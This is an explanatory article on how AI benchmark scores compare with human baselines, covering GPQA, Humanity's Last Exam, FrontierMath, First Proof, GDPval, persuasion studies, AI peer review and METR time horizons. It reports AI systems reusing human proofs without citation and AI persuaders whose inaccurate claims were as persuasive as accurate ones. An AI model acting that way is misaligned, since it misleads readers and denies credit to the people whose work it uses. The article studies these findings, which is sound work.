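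*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) disputes comparisons between model and human scores on language-understanding benchmarks. The models answered every question in each test, while the people often answered only a small sample. The answer keys contain errors, which a model can learn to reproduce from training examples with similar errors. The benchmarks' creators also published little about who the human annotators were, what they were paid or how they prepared. Leaderboards compare the best of many models with typical crowd workers, although the best person would be a fairer comparison.

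Given these objections, DeBERTa's half-point lead doesn't show whether the model or people were better. Finding out would have required paying skilled readers to take the full tests and experts to correct the answer keys. Instead, developers moved to harder tests, with questions that most crowd workers couldn't answer.

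## Questions written by specialists: experts as the answer key

Crowd workers cannot write or check questions about organic synthesis, so the makers of harder tests had specialists write the answer key. Some of the best-known tests of this kind have no human score.

### GPQA and the skilled outsiders

Rein and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, and other specialists in the same field then tried to answer it. Highly skilled people from outside the field also tried, with unrestricted web access, and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

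The outsiders scored 34 percent, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The specialists, who held or were pursuing doctorates, scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after an adjustment for errors identified in retrospect. Random guessing would give 25 percent. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, the outsiders knew about 12 percent of the answers and the specialists about 53 percent.

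Rein and colleagues wanted a wide gap between the specialists' and outsiders' scores. If specialists who have never seen a question reach its writer's answer, that answer is probably right, and if capable outsiders fail even with full web access, the question probably requires training in the field. Without the specialists' score, nobody could tell a hard question from a faulty one, since outsiders would miss both. The outsiders are also in much the same position as someone who has to check the work of an AI system that is more capable than they are.

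Even so, the specialists disagreed with the key on about a third of the questions, and some of those disagreements may not have been the specialists' mistakes. Researchers therefore mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because the specialists had answered them correctly and most outsiders hadn't. This selection makes the key more reliable, but it also favours the specialists whose answers decided it. That may partly explain why they scored more than 11 points higher on the subset than the experts OpenAI recruited later.

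GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. Within about two years, developers were citing GPQA as an example of how quickly models can saturate a test.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI designed Humanity's Last Exam to stay difficult for longer. It has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, from Roman inscriptions to the tendons of hummingbirds. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The two organisations' paper on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports no human score. Its claim that models fall far short of the "expert human frontier" compares each model with the combined knowledge of all the contributors, each writing about their own speciality.

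Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then improved and selected the questions, but they didn't have to verify every solution in full.

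This filter can greatly increase the share of wrong answers in the key. When the key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked as a mistake, and the question passes. Suppose 4 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models never matched it. All 2,800 faulty questions would pass, and they would make up 22 percent of the 13,000 that went to the reviewers.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, used one of its own tools and independent specialists to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The other 20 percent depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was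 oganesson, although scientists have only ever made five atoms of it and predict that it would be a solid. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which developed the exam, ran their own review of its biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single objection was enough to flag a question. The developers argue that several reviewers are necessary because one of them may know a decades-old paper that settles the answer. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. For the whole exam, they estimate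 a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent, based on audits of 200 questions at a time. They have promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

The number of reviewers does seem to explain much of the difference between the two estimates. The point about contributors' own experiments is a weaker defence, because the same paper describes its answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An answer based on one person's unpublished lab work may be right, but nobody else can check it.

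The problem extends beyond biology and chemistry. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue required assuming a limit on the number of load cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

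### How wrong keys distort high scores

Suppose an exam has 100 questions and 15 of the official answers are wrong, which is roughly the rate that Humanity's Last Exam estimates. A model that answered every question correctly would score 85.

| Invented model | Right on the 85 sound questions | Matches with the 15 wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Makes a few mistakes | 80 | 0 | 80 |
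| Repeats common errors | 78 | 10 | 88 |

The third model gets the highest score even though it has the least knowledge. Something like this seems to happen in practice. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse concluded from the US pharmacy standard that the ampoule should be used immediately. It also found that AI research tools often reach the exam's answer by relying on a misleading set of slides.

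Errors in the answer key matter much less while scores are low. GPT-5 scored about 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. With 15 errors in the key per hundred questions, those errors would account for at most a fifth of its 75 misses. For a model that scored 80 percent without matching any of the wrong answers, they would account for 15 of its 20 misses. The key therefore has to be most accurate when models become good enough that a few faulty questions can decide which ranks first.

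### FrontierMath's human teams

Mathematics should have fewer disputed answers, since an author can prove that an answer is right. In 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to questions that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A program can check the answers.

The pooled human score of 35 percent comes from a competition Epoch held on 30 March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*. Eight teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts each tried 23 problems without AI tools. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares their results with those of o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was then among the best on the test. Epoch reweighted the scores because the competition had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark.

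| Participant | Competition problems solved (percent) | After reweighting (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19 | 30 |
| o4-mini | 22 | 37 |
| All teams together | 35 | 52 |

The model beat the average team but fell short of the teams' pooled score. Neither score is a fair human baseline by itself. Sixteen of the problems came from four advanced subjects, and no team had experts in all four, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. The pooled score counts up to eight human attempts at each problem but only one by the model. Extra attempts help models too. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 harder problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across the two.

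Epoch concluded that the most informative human baseline was between 30 and 50 percent. That range relies on reweighted scores, which look too high. Reweighting predicted that o4-mini would score 37 percent on the full benchmark, but it scored 19. If the human scores were inflated by the same factor, the average team would score about 15 percent and all the teams together about 27. But people would probably have done better with more than four and a half hours. Some of them spent about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem, while o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes for each one.

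Models improved so quickly that the choice of baseline soon stopped mattering. Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13 percent. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached about 88 percent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. The human competition used no Tier 4 problems, so it provides no human score for comparison.

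The test also changed during this time. Digital Applied (2026) reports that an audit by Epoch found small but critical errors in 42 percent of the original FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, released in June 2026, has 338 problems, only 12 fewer than the original, so Epoch seems to have repaired most of the faulty ones. Even if every error had made the official answer wrong, the corrections would explain little of the rise, because a model that scored 5 percent on the old version would have been right on about 9 percent of the sound problems. The errors matter more for the human baseline, because Epoch marked the teams' answers before the audit and may have rejected some correct ones.

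OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used for its tests, along with their solutions, so small differences between its models and others warrant caution. But this access can't mainly explain the high scores, because a rival company's model had already reached 88 percent.

### First Proof

FrontierMath's problems need short answers that a program can check, whereas research mathematicians mostly write proofs. *First Proof* (2026) proposed testing models on questions that mathematicians had met in their own research and solved, but not yet put online. In February its organisers published ten such questions, with the answers encrypted, for anyone to try, but they didn't grade the results. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

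For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and another specialist refereed each human proof. The organisers tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two that followed easily from published results. They then gave ten problems to four AI systems, which had 24 hours and no human help.

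Two or three referees assessed each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or unacceptable. The first two ratings counted as a pass. When they hesitated between minor and major revisions, they had to decide whether they would trust another mathematician's repair without checking it.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system got six or seven right, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Nature reported that the models fell short of the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, and Husain (2026) was headlined *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*.

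People scored 100 percent by design, because every problem on the test had already been solved by someone. No mathematician attempted all ten. The contributors worked on questions from their own fields, taking from a few hours to several months. The June result therefore shows that the systems couldn't yet match ten groups of specialists, each working on its own problem. A single mathematician would probably have solved far fewer than seven in a day.

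Human solution times also poorly predicted which problems would be difficult for the models. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that he spent a third of his working time for about two weeks solving his geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about random processes took its contributors four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new method that impressed the referees.

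Referees can also accept a correct answer that isn't in the key. One problem asked for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality holds. Its contributors could prove the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One system missed that result but proved the inequality for two infinite families of other values, one of which seems to be new. A program that compared this answer with the contributors' would have marked it wrong, but all three referees recommended only minor revisions.

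The referees also noticed plagiarism. Two systems closely adapted a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed one of the problems, and reused his labels for the parts of a figure without citing him. One referee, apparently Schwartz, wrote that, given the other papers cited, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". Both solutions still passed, because the rules didn't allow referees to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for poor citations.

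Solutions in the third batch, in October 2026, were graded separately for correctness, exposition and attribution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that combines several companies' models, solved nine of ten new problems, up from seven in June. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, two more than OpenAI's earlier model, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. First Proof (2026) reports that every problem was solved by at least one system, although a system built on a freely downloadable model solved none.

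Each batch had ten problems, so a gain of two could easily come from an easier selection. The number of problems that no system solved fell from three in June to zero in October, which is stronger evidence of progress.

First Proof may also find it harder to obtain problems that people have solved without AI. The share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

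### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no answer key, and every mathematician who has tried to solve it has failed. Evaluators can still check a machine's solution by having a computer verify the proof. A person or another program writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

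*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its agent wrote proofs in Lean and solved nine of the problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 listed open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had completely solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent.

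These numbers can't be compared with a human score, and the success rate depends heavily on which problems someone chose. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures, which gives a better idea of how a model would do on an ordinary open question.

Computer checking also saves experts much time. In June, First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 short solutions. About 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves roughly 216 for people to check. At First Proof's rate, checking those would take about 166 referees, and many of the papers are probably harder to read than First Proof's solutions. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

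People still have to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the original question. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, concerns positive whole numbers. If someone left out "positive" when formalising it, a model could refute the formal version with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker would rightly accept the refutation, but the model would have answered a different question. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

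Both a computer and outside experts checked OpenAI's most prominent result, a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released the proof on 26 October 2026. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that a committee of five experts accepted it in November.

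Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee also criticised OpenAI's proof for not properly crediting the earlier human work it relies on. A proof checker can't detect this fault, because a missing citation doesn't make an argument invalid. Finding it requires people who know the literature, like the referees who recognised Schwartz's labels.

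## Paid professional work: experts as producers and graders

Most paid work has no answer key, and a computer can't check it the way it can check a proof. Two lawyers can write very different memos on the same question, and both can be good. Researchers have two main ways to compare a machine with professionals on such work. They can have some professionals do the job and others choose between their results and the machine's, or they can measure what the work achieves.

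### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in OpenAI's *GDPval*. They started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. From each, they chose the occupations that have the highest total earnings and are done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and journalists.

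Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times. The main results come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Half of the 220 would take a professional five hours or more.

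To compare a model with the human author, OpenAI gave the model the same request and files. Other professionals in the occupation then ranked the unlabelled results, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because experts could sometimes guess the source from the style, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

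The main measure is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6 percent. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 39.0 percent and its older GPT-4o 12.5 percent. All of these models are now out of date. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's scores rose roughly linearly. At the rate of improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the company's models would have passed 50 percent by early 2026.

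### How often the graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each grader's verdict a number: 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so they agree fully if they give the same verdict and by half if only one of them calls a tie. The average was 70.8 percent.

This agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because graders sometimes agree by chance. If a model wins half its comparisons, two graders who toss coins will agree half the time. Chance agreement is higher for a weak model. Ignoring ties, two graders who each rejected GPT-4o's work at random 87.5 percent of the time would agree on 78 percent of tasks. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, so graders agreed less than average on the strongest models, where the results were closest.

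Some of the disagreement probably arose because professionals value different things. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when the researchers told it to check its files for formatting errors and had it make several attempts. This improvement came without any new knowledge of law or accounting, though clients care whether a report looks professional.

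### What a 50 percent rate means

A score of 50 percent means that graders comparing one piece of work from the model with one from a professional would rate the model's at least as good half the time. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model can do half of the professional's job. A 50 percent score is slightly below parity, because ties count in the model's favour. Two equally good professionals who tied in 10 percent of their comparisons would each score 55 percent against the other.

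The rate also counts every loss equally. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals re-examine the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was usable but weaker. In 23 percent of the ratings, they thought it should have won, and in 29 percent they judged it bad or catastrophic. About 3 percent of these ratings were "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons, about one in 55 pieces of its work would be catastrophic.

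This matters for the savings that the study estimates. In its simplest scenario, a professional reviews the model's work and redoes it if it isn't good enough. The expected cost of a task is

C = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, w the model's win rate and H the cost of having a professional do the task. For GPT-5, M is under a dollar, R is $86 and H is $361. The total is about $307, which saves $54 a task.

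The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result. If the reviewer missed one catastrophic mistake in ten, about one would get through every 550 tasks. Using the model saves roughly $30,000 over 550 tasks, so it would lose money if such a mistake cost more than that. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic errors. But they also left out the professionals' own errors and the time someone would normally spend checking the professionals' work.

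GDPval's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each request contains everything the model needs, and the model has no clients or colleagues to talk to. GPT-5 did worse in an experiment that cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Twelve accountants

A year later, a smaller study of accountants had a one-sided result. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) describes how the company Mercor hired 12 licensed junior accountants who averaged five and a half years' experience. Each worked without AI on four exercises in closing a company's books at the end of the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table.

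The accountants averaged about 37 percent, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Other leading models also scored at or near 100 percent. In early 2025, the best models still scored below the accountants' average.

Licensed accountants scored 37 percent on exercises that Mercor had simplified from its benchmark APEX-Accounting, but this doesn't mean that they get most of their work wrong. The benchmark's designers wrote the tasks to defeat AI models. The tasks contain hidden requirements that build on one another, so one overlooked number can ruin most of the answer. The designers expected a junior accountant to score 30 percent and a mid-level one 55. One of them told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". In a real job, the accountants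 would also have had colleagues to ask and known the company.

The simplification matters for the models' scores too. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a top score of 71.5 percent on the full benchmark, from the summer of 2026. Its tasks require using several programs and working from incomplete records. The study therefore shows that models are much better than junior accountants at careful searching and calculation in a well-defined exercise. With only four exercises, it can't show much about the rest of accounting, even if more accountants did the same four.

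Mercor recruits professionals to write and grade tests for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in how people interpret the result. Barton concludes that future benchmarks should include work that no single person could do, and notes that some tasks already take several experts tens of hours to build. That may be right, but building such benchmarks is also a service that Mercor sells. To the company's credit, Barton warns that the results don't show that accountants are replaceable, and explains how the test's design lowered the accountants' scores.

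Mercor originally planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped the plan because the models scored perfectly without help, so a person could not have improved the results. The original comparison would have been more useful to an accounting firm, since its staff can use the models too.

The full benchmark also shows how much agreement depends on what graders have to decide. Its experts wrote a list of about 14 criteria for each task, and Mercor (2026) reports that an AI grader agreed with the experts 97 percent of the time. In GDPval, an AI grader agreed with professionals 66 percent of the time, and professionals agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. Checking whether a table contains the right total is much easier than deciding which of two reports is better. But graders who follow a list of criteria can't give credit for anything the experts didn't think of when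 they wrote it.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Researchers can measure persuasion without graders by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

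| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | did best in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | received the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | chose the topics, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
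| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. The AI models still beat every group, by margins ranging from 4.1 points over the coached debaters to 8.2 points over random members of the public. No individual had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

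The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see its instructions, and read what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. After using it, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive.

Limiting the AI made a much bigger difference. Normally it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.7 points either way. Because they applied both limits at once, the experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered more.

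They attribute the AI's advantage mainly to the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters tied with the limited AI while making only about five claims per conversation. If anything, each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive than each of the AI's.

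### Which comparison is fair?

The AI's normal results are more relevant to a political campaign that wants to know whether the AI or people will change more minds by text message, because the campaign wouldn't slow the AI to a person's typing speed. The limited version is a better test of whether the AI argues more skilfully in the same amount of text, and the coached debaters did as well as the AI in that version.

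Neither result shows who would win a spoken debate. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, and most people talk several times faster. The experiments also stopped people from pasting text, which kept out AI-written answers but also the prepared text that campaign staff can normally use.

The best measure of fundraising is how much people give. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is strong evidence about small donations in a text chat, but the canvassers couldn't see or hear the strangers they were trying to persuade.

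A follow-up in September 2026 showed that the gap matters less in practice. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI only 1.5 points ahead. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The measure also counts persuasion by false claims as success, which may suit a campaign but not a voter who wants good advice. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

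### When the machine's review is more thorough

This finding raises a problem for tests in which people choose between two pieces of expert work. A reader who can't check the details may judge a longer list of points to be better work, whether or not the points are right.

Peer review, in which researchers comment on one another's papers, is a good test of this. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to comment on drafts before journal submission. The reviews were unusually good, and 88 percent of the authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each pair of human and AI reviews twice, once in each order.

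Shown only the reviews, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 pairs, and in the other two its choice depended on which review came first. When it also had the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. Because an AI judge may favour another model's writing, King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs each without knowing the source of each review. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI kept its advantage among reviews of similar length, and when the human reviews were rewritten in the AI's style (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*), so length and polish don't explain the result.

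However, the editors had not read the manuscripts (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026), so they could tell which review was clearer and raised more points, but not whether its criticisms were justified. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects and that few of the papers were qualitative. The editors' preference is therefore good evidence that the AI reviews looked more useful to an experienced reader, but weaker evidence that the reviews were actually more useful.

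A separate check of the reviews against the manuscripts helps fill this gap. In that check, 57 of 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5 percent) judged the claim wrong, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9 percent) for the human reviewers. So the AI wasn't being thorough by adding false statements. But a correct criticism can be trivial. A specialist who sees that a paper's data can't answer its main question may help the author more with one paragraph than the AI does with thirty accurate remarks, and a count of errors wouldn't show this.

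rapidPeer is meant to improve papers, but King and Worthington didn't measure whether either kind of review did so. They could test this by randomly giving authors one kind of review or the other and asking specialists to compare the revised papers. An easier change would be to have the judges read each manuscript and write down its main problems first, as MYCIN's graders wrote their own prescriptions before marking the others. If a judge then found a serious problem in the AI's review that wasn't in their own notes, they could check the manuscript for it.

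GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes when they first judged a task, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional would need to do it. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because a stronger model's work can replace the professional's as the reference. The comparison would then no longer need a professional's work, but people would still have to judge between two pieces of work that might both be better than their own. A grader can often confirm an error that someone else has pointed out, but if both models miss the same error, the grader has to find it unaided.

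## Expert working time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a professional, which GDPval scores do not reflect. It pays professionals to do timed tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. A program checks the results, so nobody has to choose between two good pieces of work.

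### How METR times people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

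METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the models. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. For tasks that take only seconds, METR's staff acted as baseliners and used a tool that stopped the clock when they answered. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

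A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so two and eight hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean gives equal weight to someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long, which suits the data because people's times on a task tend to differ by multiples. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts the models' results better than the ordinary average. When they had no usable successful attempt, they estimated the length themselves, as they did for 21 tasks in the first version.

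### From human times to a horizon

Each model tries each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a version of the item response formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from the models' own answers. METR estimates h and β for each model. The 50 percent horizon is h, because a task of that length makes t/h equal to one. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon follows from both:

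t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 would succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon would be one hour. With the same 50 percent horizon but a slope of 0.5, its 80 percent horizon would be 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the first study, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, which imply a slope close to 1.

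### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, although people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts current results, explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model could also run for much longer than its horizon without achieving anything. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, the first paper's lead author, describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour maths problems, which a thousand people could do in an hour, don't make a thousand-hour task.

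A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed at some two-hour tasks every time and fail at others every time, even though its average success rate on them is about 50 percent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a model tried a task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of cases. METR's curve would have predicted about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. Running a model again on a task it has just failed is therefore unlikely to help much.

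The human in the comparison is new to the work. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on problems from METR's own software. The software's maintainers fixed three of them in five minutes each, while outside professionals took 69 to 93 minutes. On a fourth problem, the maintainers took 20 minutes and the outsider took 113. The models' results fitted the outsiders' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

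### Results from 2025 to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249). They calculated that if that trend continued, models would probably reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured some of the same models again.

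| Model | Horizon on 170 tasks (minutes) | Horizon on 228 tasks (minutes) | 95 percent interval on 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and the later GPT-4's fell by 57 percent, although the models hadn't changed. Because the weaker models' horizons fell and the stronger ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR also switched to different software for running the models, but this had only a small effect, and it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Even the measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

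By then the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she thought that prediction was much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that it had to build much longer tasks. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

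### Longer tasks and judgment

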